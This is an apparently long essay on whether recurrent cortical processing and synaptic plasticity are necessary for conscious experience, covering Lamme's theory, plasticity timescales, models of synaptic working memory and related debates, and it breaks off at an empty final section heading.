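# Whether Recurrent Processing with Synaptic Plasticity Is Necessary for Conscious Experience

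## Recurrence, plasticity and what it means to call them necessary

Recurrent processing is brain activity in which neurons send signals back to the neurons that drove them, or sideways to their neighbours. Synaptic plasticity is the strengthening or weakening of connections between neurons as a result of their activity. Some theorists hold that conscious experience requires recurrent processing that causes synaptic plasticity. Others hold that it requires recurrent processing but not plasticity, or that it requires neither. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on vision.

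Suppose an experimenter shows someone a photograph of a face for a twentieth of a second. Signals from the eye enter the visual cortex at the back of the brain and pass from area to area. According to Lamme (2006), a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, each level needs only about 10 milliseconds. The information has therefore spread through the whole brain within 100 to 150 milliseconds, and the brain is already preparing possible movements in response. Along the way, single neurons respond selectively to colour, motion or depth, and some respond to faces. This first passage is called the feedforward sweep. Lamme argued that the sweep produces no reportable experience on its own, however far it reaches.

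Feedback begins while the sweep is still under way. In his part of *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), Lamme put the first exchanges between higher and lower visual areas at around 200 milliseconds, about when the sweep reaches frontal motor areas. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, Supèr and colleagues (2001) found that some activity in the first cortical area to receive signals from the eye, occurring later than 100 milliseconds, dropped away when the monkey failed to see the stimulus. They cited evidence that this later activity depends on feedback from other visual areas. The figures don't match exactly, but a fair reading is that feedback begins somewhere between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

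*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* describes how a second picture, shown about 40 milliseconds after the first, can keep the viewer from seeing the first at all, even though the first still triggers a feedforward sweep. If feedback continues uninterrupted and spreads to frontal and parietal areas, the viewer can say that the picture showed a face. By then, some synapses will probably have changed strength, whether for a few milliseconds or for months.

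### The terms

A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like for the system to be in a state, whether or not it can report that state. A person looking at a photograph of a face has an experience in this sense, but the camera that took the photograph presumably did not.

Access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Theorists disagree about whether experience can occur without it. Lamme (2018) asked in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* whether visual consciousness is about seeing or about knowing that one sees. Phillips, in *The methodological puzzle*, uses "access hypothesis" for the view that only information already mobilised into a brain-wide workspace is conscious. Critics of that view think that information merely in contact with the workspace can also be part of experience.

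Feedforward processing runs in one direction, from the senses up through the cortical areas. In recurrent processing, higher areas also send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within an area exchange signals with each other. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, pointed out that these connections change a neuron's tuning from moment to moment. A neuron that first responds to a short edge may then fire more or less strongly depending on the larger figure the edge belongs to.

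That shift in tuning is different from synaptic plasticity, which is a change in the connections themselves, so that the same signal has a different effect when it next arrives. Signals can go round a loop and alter the firing of every neuron in it without changing the strength of any connection. Recurrent processing and plasticity tend to occur together in living brains because feedback makes the sending and receiving neurons active at nearly the same time, which is the condition for Hebbian plasticity. This makes them hard to separate by experiment, even though they are easy to distinguish in theory.

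### Three forms of the claim

The claim that experience needs plasticity can mean different things. The strongest version requires synapses to be changing while the experience occurs. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, defends a requirement of this kind for learning, which must continue throughout every conscious experience. A weaker version requires only that the system be capable of plasticity, even if it is not changing at that moment. A third version requires that earlier learning has shaped the system, but allows its connections to stay fixed from then on.

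A brain could meet one of these requirements without meeting another. A hypothetical drug locks every synapse in the viewer's brain at its present strength for one second and does nothing else, so signals still travel as before, including feedback. The experimenter flashes the face during that second. The brain meets the requirement of past change, since years of looking at faces shaped its connections, but not the requirement of change during the experience. Whether it meets the requirement of being able to change depends on what "able" means. A sleeping pianist has the ability to play but can't use it while asleep, and anyone who defends this version of the claim has to say which sense of "able" matters.

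Even without the drug, the flash might not push any synapse past the point at which it would change. The brain would then be able to change but would not be changing. A system that lacks only past change requires a more far-fetched case, in which someone builds a copy of the viewer's brain neuron by neuron, with the right connection strengths from the start and nothing to stop them changing. The copy has learned nothing, yet when the face appears, its synapses change just as the original's would. So change during the experience implies the ability to change, but not past change.

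Hoel has an actual system in mind, the large language model, which passes one test and fails the others. Training sets the model's connection strengths, and they ordinarily stay fixed once the developer deploys it.

All three versions also leave open where in the system the change has to happen. Some synapse in a living brain is probably always changing, so if any change counted, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. A theorist who wants plasticity to matter has to tie it to the circuits that carry the experience. Hoel raises the same issue about machines: attaching a small learning module to a language model would not necessarily make the model conscious of its conversations.

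### Necessary, sufficient, enabling, consequent

A condition is necessary for experience if experience never occurs without it. It is sufficient if experience always occurs when the condition holds. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, since a room can be full of oxygen with nothing burning in it.

Some of the literature on recurrence claims both necessity and sufficiency. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* presents Lamme's hypothesis as the claim that a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it feeds information back. Kozuch's *A new low* gives a more guarded version, in which local recurrence in the visual cortex is necessary and sufficient only if certain background conditions hold. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* finds strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary but calls its sufficiency unclear. Hoel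 claims only that continual learning, meaning learning that goes on throughout a system's operation, is necessary. That position does not imply that a dish of cultured neurons has experiences whenever its synapses strengthen.

Something can be necessary for experience without being part of what experience consists in. Experience ends within seconds if the blood supply to the brain stops, but blood flow only enables the processes that make up experience. Plasticity might also only enable them. Learning may build a visual cortex that can distinguish a face from a house, and the cortex may then work with fixed connections. This reading applies most readily to plasticity that occurred before the experience. Those who insist on change during the experience usually make the stronger claim that the change is part of what the experience consists in.

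Recurrent activity might also give rise to experience and, as a separate effect, trigger synaptic change. Plasticity would then follow nearly every experience without being necessary for any of them. Lamme came close to this view in 2006. He reasoned that recurrence triggers plasticity, identified consciousness with recurrence, and concluded that we need consciousness to learn. His conclusion makes experience necessary for learning, which is the converse of the claim that learning is necessary for experience. The two claims are easy to confuse because, under either one, experience and synaptic change would usually occur together.

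Researchers have met this problem before with activity in the front of the brain, which regularly accompanies reports of a stimulus. In his part of Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme cites experiments which suggest that much of this activity has more to do with reporting and performing the task than with experiencing the stimulus. Not everyone agrees with him, but anyone who argues that a process is necessary for experience because it always accompanies experience has to rule out the possibility that it serves reporting or the task instead.

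### What would count against the claim

A single clear case of experience without plasticity would refute the claim that plasticity is necessary for experience, and the same holds for recurrence. A case of plasticity without experience would refute only the claim that plasticity is sufficient. For example, if people can learn from stimuli they never consciously see, then synaptic change does not guarantee experience, but experience might still require it.

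When plasticity and consciousness disappear together, this is weaker evidence for the necessity claim than it seems. If a drug abolishes plasticity and the patient loses consciousness, plasticity may have been necessary for experience. But the result fits equally well if experience depended on recurrent signalling, the drug disrupted that signalling, and plasticity failed as a side effect.

Different cases would also refute different versions of the claim. If synapses must change during the experience, a single moment of experience in which none of the relevant synapses changed would be enough to refute the claim. If the system must only be able to change, a refutation would require a system that has experiences but cannot change at all. If the synapses must have changed in the past, it would require something like the assembled copy, with experiences but no history of learning, which no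 laboratory can produce.

Even the still moment, the easiest of these cases, is hard to demonstrate. The viewer says "a face" perhaps half a second after the picture has gone, so something has to carry the information across that gap. If a synaptic change carries it, the case doesn't show experience without plasticity. If nothing carries it, the viewer has nothing to report and the experimenter records the picture as unseen. So an experience that left no trace, which would be a counterexample to the claim, would never appear in the data as an experience.

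Lamme describes an experiment in which subjects watched a stream of letters at the centre of a screen and reported the white vowels, while square figures occasionally appeared in the textured background. Half of the subjects said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, but recordings still showed recurrent exchanges between visual areas in response to the unreported squares. These subjects may never have experienced the squares, or they may have experienced them and forgotten. Related experiments, in which people fail to notice that an object in a scene has changed, provide evidence that unattended objects leave a brief representation, which people can report until a new scene or an eye movement erases it. Lamme thought that forgetting could not be ruled out for the squares either.

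Retention does not have to be synaptic, though. Stanislas Dehaene, who speaks for the global workspace theory in Mudrik and colleagues, says that a widespread assembly of neurons, once active, can keep information in mind for as long as the person needs it. Continued firing could in principle retain the information for the half second without any synapse changing, so a report of an experience does not prove that a synapse changed. But short-term plasticity, which fades within milliseconds to minutes, works over the same interval, so an experimenter would have to show that firing alone retained the information. A report made while the picture is still on the screen shortens the interval but does not eliminate it. Patients who forget an experience a minute later do not settle the matter either, since synaptic changes may have occurred and then faded.

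One response is to stop treating reports as the final authority. Lamme proposed giving neural measurements the same weight as behaviour, partly because people need attention, memory or inner speech to establish even for themselves that they had an experience. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that if recurrence is the only evidence of an unreported experience, it is unclear how anyone could test whether experience accompanies recurrence. The objection applies equally to inferring experience from synaptic change.

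### The positions

Among the theories Mudrik and colleagues cover, only Lamme's holds that recurrent exchange within the visual areas may be enough for experience, without access. Dehaene ties consciousness to the availability of information across the brain, and on his account information that exists only in synaptic strengths remains unconscious. Higher-order theorists require that the brain also represent or monitor its own perceptual state. Integrated information theorists hold that an experience is a structure of causes and effects among the parts of a system. None of these four accounts requires ongoing synaptic change.

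Other theorists give plasticity a larger role. In his Radical Plasticity Thesis, Cleeremans (2011) argues that knowledge of one's own internal states, and the emotional value of that knowledge, are constitutive of experience and can emerge only through learning or plasticity. Jura (2020), in *Synaptic clock as a neural substrate of consciousness*, relates the temporal character of experience directly to plasticity mechanisms. Hoel requires learning at every conscious moment. Overgaard and Jensen, in *Consciousness and Neural Plasticity*, suggest more modestly that a theory relating consciousness to neural processes should reflect that neural structures can change. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, deny that recurrent processing can explain consciousness, because a feedforward network can have the same inputs and outputs as a recurrent one.

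## How synapses change, from milliseconds to months

Whether synaptic change can be part of an experience depends on how quickly synapses change. At most excitatory synapses in the cortex, when a brief electrical pulse (a spike) reaches the end of the sending neuron's fibre, it releases glutamate from small packets called vesicles. The glutamate crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron, slightly raising its voltage. The connection's strength depends on how much glutamate the sending neuron releases and how strongly the receiving neuron responds. Activity can alter either of these.

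A "fast" mechanism of synaptic change can be one that requires two events to occur close together, one that soon alters how the synapse behaves, or one whose effect is brief. These times can differ greatly within a single mechanism. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the triggering spikes must fall within tens of milliseconds of each other, but the change takes much longer to appear and may last for hours. How soon the synapse behaves differently matters most for a percept that forms in a few hundred milliseconds.

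### Facilitation and depression

The quickest changes happen in the sending neuron. *Recurrent synapses and circuits in the CA3 region of the hippocampus* (Le Duigou, Simonnet and colleagues, 2014) reviews recordings from pairs of connected neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose neurons excite one another. When a spike reaches the sending neuron's terminal, calcium enters and triggers the release of glutamate. Some of the calcium lingers, so a second spike soon afterwards is more likely to release glutamate. This effect, called facilitation, is strongest 20 to 70 milliseconds after the first spike and ends at about 500 milliseconds.

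The first spike also uses up vesicles. A terminal in CA3 holds 150 to 270 on average, but only 1 to 15 sit close enough to the membrane for immediate release. If the terminal replaces them slowly, the second spike releases less glutamate. This is called depression, and full recovery can take several seconds. Both processes occur at the same synapses. A large first response uses up more vesicles, so the second response tends to be smaller, while a small first response tends to be followed by a larger one.

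Repeated firing produces slower versions of facilitation. Augmentation builds up gradually and lasts tens of seconds, and another enhancement on the sending side lasts minutes.

None of these changes requires the receiving neuron to fire. A neuron in the visual cortex that fires twice in quick succession alters its outgoing synapses whether or not any signal comes back to it. A purely feedforward circuit can therefore have plasticity in the form of facilitation and depression.

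The standard model of the two processes, which takes its name from Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, tracks two quantities. One is *x*, the fraction of the synapse's glutamate that is available. The other is *u*, the fraction of the available glutamate that a spike releases. At each spike:

- *u* rises by *U*(1 − *u*), where *U* is its resting value;
- the synapse produces a response of *u* × *x*;
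- *x* falls by the same amount, *u* × *x*.

Between spikes, *u* decays back to *U* with time constant τF, and *x* recovers to 1 with time constant τD. In symbols, d*u*/d*t* = (*U* − *u*)/τF and d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)/τD.

Plausible values for a facilitating synapse in the prefrontal cortex are *U* = 0.2, τF = 1.5 seconds and τD = 0.2 seconds. At rest, *u* is 0.2 and *x* is 1. The first spike raises *u* to 0.36, produces a response of 0.36 and lowers *x* to 0.64. Fifty milliseconds later, *u* has fallen to about 0.355 and *x* has recovered to about 0.72. A second spike then raises *u* to 0.48, produces a response of about 0.35 and lowers *x* to 0.37.

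Now both neurons stay silent for one second. The glutamate supply recovers almost completely, to more than 0.99, but *u* falls only to about 0.35. A third spike raises *u* to 0.48, and the response is about 0.47, compared with 0.36 for a synapse at rest. The synapse kept a trace of the first two spikes, although an electrode recording only spikes would have detected nothing during that second.

The size of the trace depends on when the third spike arrives. Only 100 milliseconds after the second spike, the response would be about 0.35, because the shortage of glutamate cancels the facilitation. It would be about 0.50 after half a second and 0.39 after three seconds. If the two time constants were exchanged, the response after one second would be about 0.24, so the synapse would still carry a trace, but as a weakening. The recordings from CA3, where depression outlasts facilitation, are closer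 to this case.

### Hebbian changes that fade

Facilitation strengthens a neuron's outgoing synapses regardless of which receiving neurons were active, so it cannot link two particular neurons that have just fired together for the first time. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, give this as a reason to look for a faster form of Hebbian plasticity, which requires both neurons to be active.

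Short-term plasticity can depend on the receiving neuron as well as the sending one. Manohar, Zokaei and colleagues (2019), in *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory*, cite experiments on pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and hippocampus, in which as few as 25 spikes over 500 milliseconds triggered a potentiation that began rapidly and could last up to 15 minutes. This potentiation depended on NMDA receptors in the receiving neuron. So the usual division, in which short-term plasticity depends only on the sending neuron and long-term plasticity depends on both, doesn't hold in general. Clark and Abbott (2024), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, call this division "little more than a convention".

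### Long-term potentiation and depression

Long-term change depends mainly on two types of glutamate receptor on the receiving neuron. AMPA receptors open whenever glutamate binds to them, and they carry the fast, routine signal. NMDA receptors also depend on the neuron's voltage. *Future Perspectives of NMDAR in CNS Disorders* (Capó, Rebassa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a magnesium ion blocks the NMDA receptor's channel while the neuron is at its resting voltage. Almost nothing flows through the blocked channel, even when glutamate and a second molecule (glycine or D-serine) bind to the receptor.

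If the receiving neuron is already depolarised, meaning that its voltage has risen, the magnesium ion leaves the channel. The depolarisation may come from AMPA receptors, from other inputs or from the neuron's own spikes. Sodium and calcium then enter. The receptor therefore passes calcium only when the sending neuron has released glutamate and the receiving neuron is active at nearly the same time, which is Hebb's condition. (It also carries a slow current that helps to sustain activity in recurrent circuits, whether or not any synapse changes.)

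The amount of calcium influences whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. A large rise activates kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One of them, CaMKII, is essential for long-term potentiation, in which the neuron adds AMPA receptors to the synapse so that the same quantity of glutamate produces a larger response. The dendritic spine, the small protrusion on which the synapse sits, also tends to grow. A modest rise in calcium favours phosphatases, which remove phosphate groups. During the resulting long-term depression, AMPA receptors leave the synapse and the spine shrinks, sometimes until it disappears.

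Recurrent synapses seem to follow similar rules. According to Le Duigou and colleagues, about a fifth of the connections between CA3 neurons work through NMDA receptors alone before potentiation, and through both NMDA and AMPA receptors afterwards. These connections do very little while the receiving neuron is at rest, but potentiation makes them work normally. Weak connections strengthen more than strong ones, and some do not seem to strengthen.

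Magnesium leaves the channel within milliseconds, and the calcium signal in a spine lasts only tens of milliseconds. Inserting receptors takes longer. In experiments, long-term potentiation usually develops between a few seconds and about a minute after strong stimulation, and it then lasts for hours or more. Long-term depression takes longer to produce in most experiments because the standard method is several minutes of slow, repeated stimulation.

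### The order of spikes, and events seconds apart

In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. The two spikes must usually fall within some tens of milliseconds of each other. This window determines which synapses change, but the change itself develops at the slower pace of long-term potentiation or depression.

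A single pair of spikes changes a synapse very little. In *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, a review from late 2025, Madar, Milstein and colleagues note that robust strengthening requires many pairings. Pairs repeated at a low rate have little effect or even weaken the synapse, and at the calcium levels found in a living brain, pairs of single spikes may produce no change. Bursts of spikes in the receiving neuron work much better. One glimpse of a face, with a few spikes per neuron, therefore probably would not change many synapses in this way.

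The review's main subject is a different mechanism, behavioural timescale plasticity, which can produce a large change after one event. Jeffrey Magee's laboratory discovered it in mice running on a treadmill. The researchers recorded from neurons in CA1, the part of the hippocampus that receives much of CA3's output. Many CA1 neurons fire only when the animal is in a particular place. Occasionally, the dendrites (input-receiving branches) of a silent neuron produced a plateau potential, a large depolarisation lasting at least 50 milliseconds. On the following laps, the neuron fired when the mouse was near the place where this had happened.

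In brain slices, Bittner (2017) found that five pairings of weak input with a plateau greatly strengthened synapses, even when the input and plateau were seconds apart. Madar and colleagues put the time window for this effect at about five seconds on either side of the plateau, while it extends to six to eight seconds according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (April 2026). In models fitted to the recordings, the maximum strengthening is 8 to 16 times that of spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

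Calcium signals are too brief to span such a gap by themselves. The usual explanation is that an active synapse acquires a temporary chemical tag, and a plateau then changes only the tagged synapses. No one has identified the tag. CaMKII can stay active for dozens of seconds, but its activity spreads along a stretch of dendrite instead of staying at the stimulated synapse. Calcium stores inside the neuron may also be involved, since interfering with them alters the plasticity.

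A CA1 synapse active as the mouse passes a corner may strengthen or not depending on whether a plateau occurs three seconds later. If visual synapses worked this way, an event after a face had gone could determine whether seeing it changed them. Such a change could preserve the effects of an experience, but it is hard to see how the experience could consist in a change that came later.

It is also unclear how much of the brain changes in this way. Researchers have found the mechanism in CA3, where it strengthens recurrent connections, and something similar in slices of prefrontal cortex, but with a very different time course. The plateaus that trigger it are rare, by one estimate at most 0.5 per 100 spikes in a new environment and 0.2 in a familiar one. Daniel Dombeck, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, told Quanta Magazine that his laboratory finds the mechanism in some hippocampal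 cells but not all. How quickly the strengthening takes hold has not been measured well either. In the treadmill experiments it was present by the next lap, but it may have taken hold at any point in the many seconds before that.

### Consolidation

Some potentiation fades within a few hours. For it to last longer, neurons generally have to make new proteins, and drugs that block protein synthesis can prevent the later phase while leaving the early phase intact. Neuroscientists call this stabilisation of the synapse "consolidation". It takes hours, and the potentiation can then last for months. *Induction and Experience-Dependent Consolidation of Stable Long-Term Potentiation Lasting Months* (Abraham et al., 2002) reports potentiation of this duration in the rat hippocampus.

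Consolidation can also mean the gradual reorganisation of a memory across brain areas over weeks, months or years. People with damage to the hippocampus often lose memories of the period before the injury but keep much older ones, which suggests that older memories come to depend more on the cortex. One proposed mechanism is replay, in which neurons repeat a sequence of activity faster than it first occurred. The activity representing events that were seconds apart then falls close enough together for Hebbian plasticity to link them.

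In either sense, consolidation begins too late to help form the original percept. It can affect how a person sees the same face a month later, so it is relevant only to the view that experience requires past synaptic change.

### Working memory held in synapses

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds, such as a phone number you are about to dial. For decades, neuroscientists mostly attributed it to neurons that keep firing during that time. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008) proposed in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* that facilitated synapses could hold the information instead. In their network, each remembered item has its own group of mutually connected neurons. The group fires when its item appears, and its connections stay facilitated after the firing stops. An unselective input can later make the group fire again because its connections are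 stronger than those of the other groups.

The network's behavior depends on how much background input it receives. At low levels, the groups fall silent and the memory fades in about a second as facilitation decays. At intermediate levels, short bursts of firing periodically refresh the synapses. At high levels, the neurons fire throughout the delay. Adding augmentation to the model extends the silent period to around ten seconds.

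*Reactivation of latent working memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Rose et al., 2016) describes an experiment that fits this picture. Participants held two items in mind, and a cue told them which one the next test would concern. Both items were at first detectable in brain scans, but after the cue only the relevant one was. A magnetic pulse to the brain made the other item detectable again. Participants had evidently kept it in memory, since they could still be tested on it after a later cue. However, the scans might have missed weak or scattered firing, so they don't prove that the neurons were silent.

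Manohar and colleagues combine both kinds of storage in one model, with 12 neurons for features such as colour and orientation and 4 that can become linked to any combination of features. Continued firing holds the item at the centre of attention, while rapid Hebbian plasticity stores the others in synapses. Presenting one feature of a stored item, say its colour, reactivates its other features. On Dehaene's account, the person would be conscious of only the active item.

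Synaptic storage doesn't need signals to circulate continuously. In *Spike-Timing Theory of Working Memory*, Szatmáry and Izhikevich (2010) simulated 1,000 neurons in which thousands of overlapping groups formed, each with its own sequence of precisely timed spikes. Stimulating one group ten times within a second temporarily strengthened its synapses, and random noise then kept setting off its sequence. Each repetition strengthened the synapses further, so the memory lasted for tens of seconds without a looping circuit. But the model worked equally well when they replaced the synaptic change with a temporary rise in dendritic voltage, so its success cannot establish that brains use plasticity for working memory.

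Holding information and using it may also place different demands on a network. In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with short-term plasticity on several memory tasks and let them learn how to store the information. Synapses could hold an item over a short delay with little firing if the network only had to keep it. Persistent firing emerged when the network had to transform the item, and it increased with the amount of manipulation the task required. Masse, Rosen and Freedman (2020), in *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory*, likewise argue that the storage mechanism depends on the task.

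Wang, a co-author of the 2019 study, draws the stricter conclusion that silent synaptic traces are suitable for passive short-term storage but not for working memory proper, which includes manipulating information when no stimulus is present. He also rejects the argument that silent storage saves energy, on the grounds that the total number of spikes in a population doesn't increase during a delay.

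Recurrent networks can hold a memory across a delay without short-term plasticity, at least in simulations. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, trained networks with and without it to remember an object, and both kinds kept the memory despite distractors during the delay. As their title indicates, they credit plasticity with making the networks more robust and more like a brain. That is a reason to expect plasticity in real working memory, but not to think working memory requires it.

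### When neurons and synapses change together

Most models treat synapses as a slowly changing background to the activity of neurons. Clark and Abbott gave the two equal standing. Each neuron *i* in their network has an input level *x*ᵢ and an output φᵢ = tanh(*x*ᵢ), and the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* has two parts:

*W*ᵢⱼ(*t*) = *J*ᵢⱼ + *A*ᵢⱼ(*t*)

The first part is random and fixed. The second changes with activity. The two sets of equations are:

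d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼφⱼ

*p* d*A*ᵢⱼ/d*t* = −*A*ᵢⱼ + (*k*/*N*)φᵢφⱼ

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *k* sets the strength of the plasticity, and *p* sets how much more slowly synapses change than neurons. When *k* is positive, the rule is Hebbian, because the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. Much of the analysis uses *p* = 2.5, so the synapses change only a little more slowly than the neurons.

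Without plasticity, such a network is either quiet or chaotic, depending on how strong its random connections are. Hebbian plasticity slows the activity of a chaotic network, because the synapses keep pulling the neurons back towards their recent states. It can also make an otherwise quiet network active. When the plasticity is strong, the slow synaptic changes drive much of the network's behaviour, and Clark and Abbott suggest thinking of the network as synapses connected by neurons.

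Clark and Abbott also examined what happens when plasticity suddenly stops. If it was weak, the neurons keep fluctuating and retain no trace of their state at that moment. If it was stronger, they fluctuate around that state. If it was stronger still, they settle close to that state and stay there until plasticity resumes, when the fluctuations start again. Clark and Abbott call this last case freezable chaos and propose it as a mechanism for working memory, in which the brain would store a pattern by halting plasticity.

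This complicates the thought experiment in which a drug locks every synapse for one second and leaves the signals otherwise unchanged. The drug might barely affect a second of activity in a network with weak plasticity, but in a freezable network it would make the activity stop changing. If experience then stopped too, the missing plasticity and the altered activity would explain it equally well.

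Small synaptic changes could also matter. In Clark and Abbott's model of a large network, the plastic part of each connection is far smaller than the random part, but the small changes line up across many synapses and have a large combined effect. They point out that experiments on single synapses could miss plasticity of this size. Finding no change in a handful of synapses would therefore not show that the whole circuit was fixed. The model has no spikes, and every neuron connects to every other, so it provides little evidence of how strong fast Hebbian plasticity is in the visual cortex.

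### Which changes are fast enough for a percept

Feedback begins within about 200 milliseconds of a flash, so suppose that the viewer starts to see the face after about 300 milliseconds.

| Mechanism | When the synapse begins to behave differently | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | At the next spike | About half a second in CA3, longer at some prefrontal synapses |
| Depression | At the next spike | Up to several seconds |
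| Augmentation | Gradually, over repeated firing | Tens of seconds |
| Short-term Hebbian potentiation | Soon after about half a second of firing | Up to 15 minutes |
| Long-term potentiation, including the spike-timing form | Seconds to about a minute | Hours or longer |
| Long-term depression | Usually minutes | Hours or longer |
| Behavioural timescale plasticity | Not well measured, but by the next lap | At least tens of minutes |
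| Consolidation | Hours | Days to months, or longer |

Facilitation and depression are easily fast enough to occur while a percept is forming. Any neuron that fires twice in that time sends its second spike through synapses that the first has altered. But neurons also fire in response to a masked picture that the viewer never sees, and their synapses must facilitate and depress as well. A theorist who ties experience to these changes would have to explain why they accompany experience in one case and not the other, perhaps because feedback makes them larger or places them in different circuits.

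Hebbian changes better fit a theory in which feedback causes the plasticity, but they may be too slow. Half a second of firing was enough to cause potentiation. That is longer than the 300 milliseconds assumed here, but a shorter, more intense burst might also work. Among the known forms of Hebbian plasticity, only the short-term kind is a plausible candidate.

The first steps of long-term potentiation, the opening of NMDA receptors and the entry of calcium, can occur during the percept. But the synapse does not yet transmit signals differently, so by the definition used here no plasticity has occurred. A theorist could instead require only the calcium signal, but that is a chemical event that often leads to plasticity, and a synapse could meet the requirement without ever changing strength.

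Slower changes set off by earlier events may also be under way when the face appears. A synapse that began to strengthen twenty seconds before the flash could still be strengthening during it. This would meet a requirement that some relevant synapse be changing, but not a requirement that the activity underlying the experience cause the change. If someone looks at the face for a full minute, long-term potentiation has time to develop, but the person presumably saw the face well before then.

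## Lamme's theory of cortical feedback and the synaptic change it triggers

According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, visual experience consists in the exchange of signals between higher and lower visual areas, whether or not the rest of the brain is involved. Lamme also argued that this exchange changes synapses in a way that the feedforward sweep does not. His theory therefore links experience to both recurrence and plasticity, but it treats plasticity as an effect of recurrence.

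The theory dates from around 2000, when Lamme and Roelfsema distinguished feedforward from recurrent processing. *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Awareness*, an early statement of the theory, holds that awareness requires recurrent processing. It also separates awareness from attention and decision-making.

### Four stages of processing

In *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), Lamme described four stages in the brain's response to a stimulus. They differ in how far the signal travels and in whether brain areas exchange signals or only pass them forward.

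| | Within the visual areas | Reaching the frontal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Stage 1: neurons extract features such as colour, motion and shape. No experience. | Stage 2: the signal can prepare or inhibit an action. No experience. |
| Recurrent | Stage 3: higher and lower visual areas exchange signals. Experience without access. | Stage 4: the exchange spreads through the brain. Experience with access. |

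Stages 2 and 3 begin at about the same time, so the stages are not strictly sequential. Attention determines whether processing moves from the left column to the right, while experience depends only on the row. If a viewer ignores a photograph of a face, the response may go from stage 1 to stage 3 and end there. On Lamme's account, the viewer sees the face but cannot report it.

Stage 2 can involve quite sophisticated processing. In his section of the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme cites experiments in which unseen stimuli activated a brain area specialised for faces, or triggered frontal circuits that hold back a response.

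### Why experience begins at the third stage

Lamme's rivals agree that a viewer in stage 4 is conscious of the face, so he asked what about that stage makes the viewer conscious. The blog essay *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020) reconstructs his reasoning as a choice between the location of the activity and its type. Location can't be the answer, because the sweep reaches the frontal areas in stage 2 without producing experience. That leaves recurrence, which is already present in stage 3.

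This argument does not rule out that frontal activity is necessary for experience. Stage 2 shows only that it is not sufficient. Experience might require recurrence that includes the frontal areas, which is close to what global workspace theory claims. Stage 3 would then lack something essential even though its processing is recurrent.

One of Lamme's other reasons for thinking that local recurrence is enough comes from patients whose surgeons have cut the connections between the two hemispheres to control severe epilepsy. These patients say they see nothing when an object appears on their left, because the information reaches only the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak. But they can draw the object with the left hand or pick it out from a row of others. Lamme thought it unlikely that the right hemisphere lacks experience simply because it can't talk. If he is right, a patient's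 failure to report an object does not prove that the patient had no experience of it.

That point is reasonable, but someone could accept that the right hemisphere of such a patient is conscious and still deny that the local recurrence of stage 3 is enough for consciousness. The right hemisphere has its own frontal lobe and can recognise objects, choose between them and guide a hand. Visual areas exchanging signals only among themselves can do much less.

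### The argument from plasticity

Lamme's argument about synapses is meant to show that recurrence matters more than location. As he gave it in 2006, it has roughly five steps:

1. Recurrent processing makes the sending and receiving neurons active at the same time.
2. This satisfies Hebb's rule, so it triggers the processes that change synapses.
3. Stimuli that evoke recurrent processing therefore change the brain, while stimuli that evoke only a feedforward sweep have no lasting effect.
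4. The involvement of frontal areas would not make such a difference, since neurons fire the same kind of spikes at the front of the head as at the back.
5. The important boundary is therefore between feedforward and recurrent processing, and local recurrence is already on the conscious side of it.

The NMDA receptor offers a mechanism for the second step, synaptic change. When the feedforward sweep first reaches a neuron in a higher visual area, the neuron may still be close to its resting voltage, so most of its NMDA receptors stay blocked. If the neuron keeps exchanging signals with lower areas, it is already depolarised when more glutamate arrives, and the synapse may begin to change. Feedback onto a neuron in a lower area can work the same way, because signals from the eye have already depolarised that neuron.

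The third step overstates the contrast between feedforward and recurrent activity. During the feedforward sweep, one neuron fires and the neuron it drives fires about 10 milliseconds later. This order and interval suit spike-timing-dependent plasticity, so feedforward activity can satisfy Hebb's rule too. Facilitation doesn't require the receiving neuron to fire at all. Lamme himself noted that masked pictures can influence later choices, so a stimulus can leave some trace even when the viewer doesn't see it.

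A more careful version of the argument is that recurrence causes *more* plasticity. A single feedforward sweep gives each pair of neurons only a few spikes, which will rarely change a synapse by much. A recurrent exchange can repeat the pairing for hundreds of milliseconds while keeping the receiving neuron depolarised. This is plausible, but it means that recurrent and feedforward processing differ only in how much plasticity they cause. A strong feedforward signal, repeated often enough, might change a synapse more than a brief recurrent exchange would.

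The fourth step has a similar problem. Frontal neurons fire ordinary spikes, but widespread recurrence might last longer than local recurrence and so cause more synaptic change. Lamme's evidence against this was that people can learn from stimuli they don't attend to, which suggests that learning does not need the frontal areas. Whether these people experienced the stimuli is part of the dispute.

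### Is plasticity a condition, an explanation or a conjecture?

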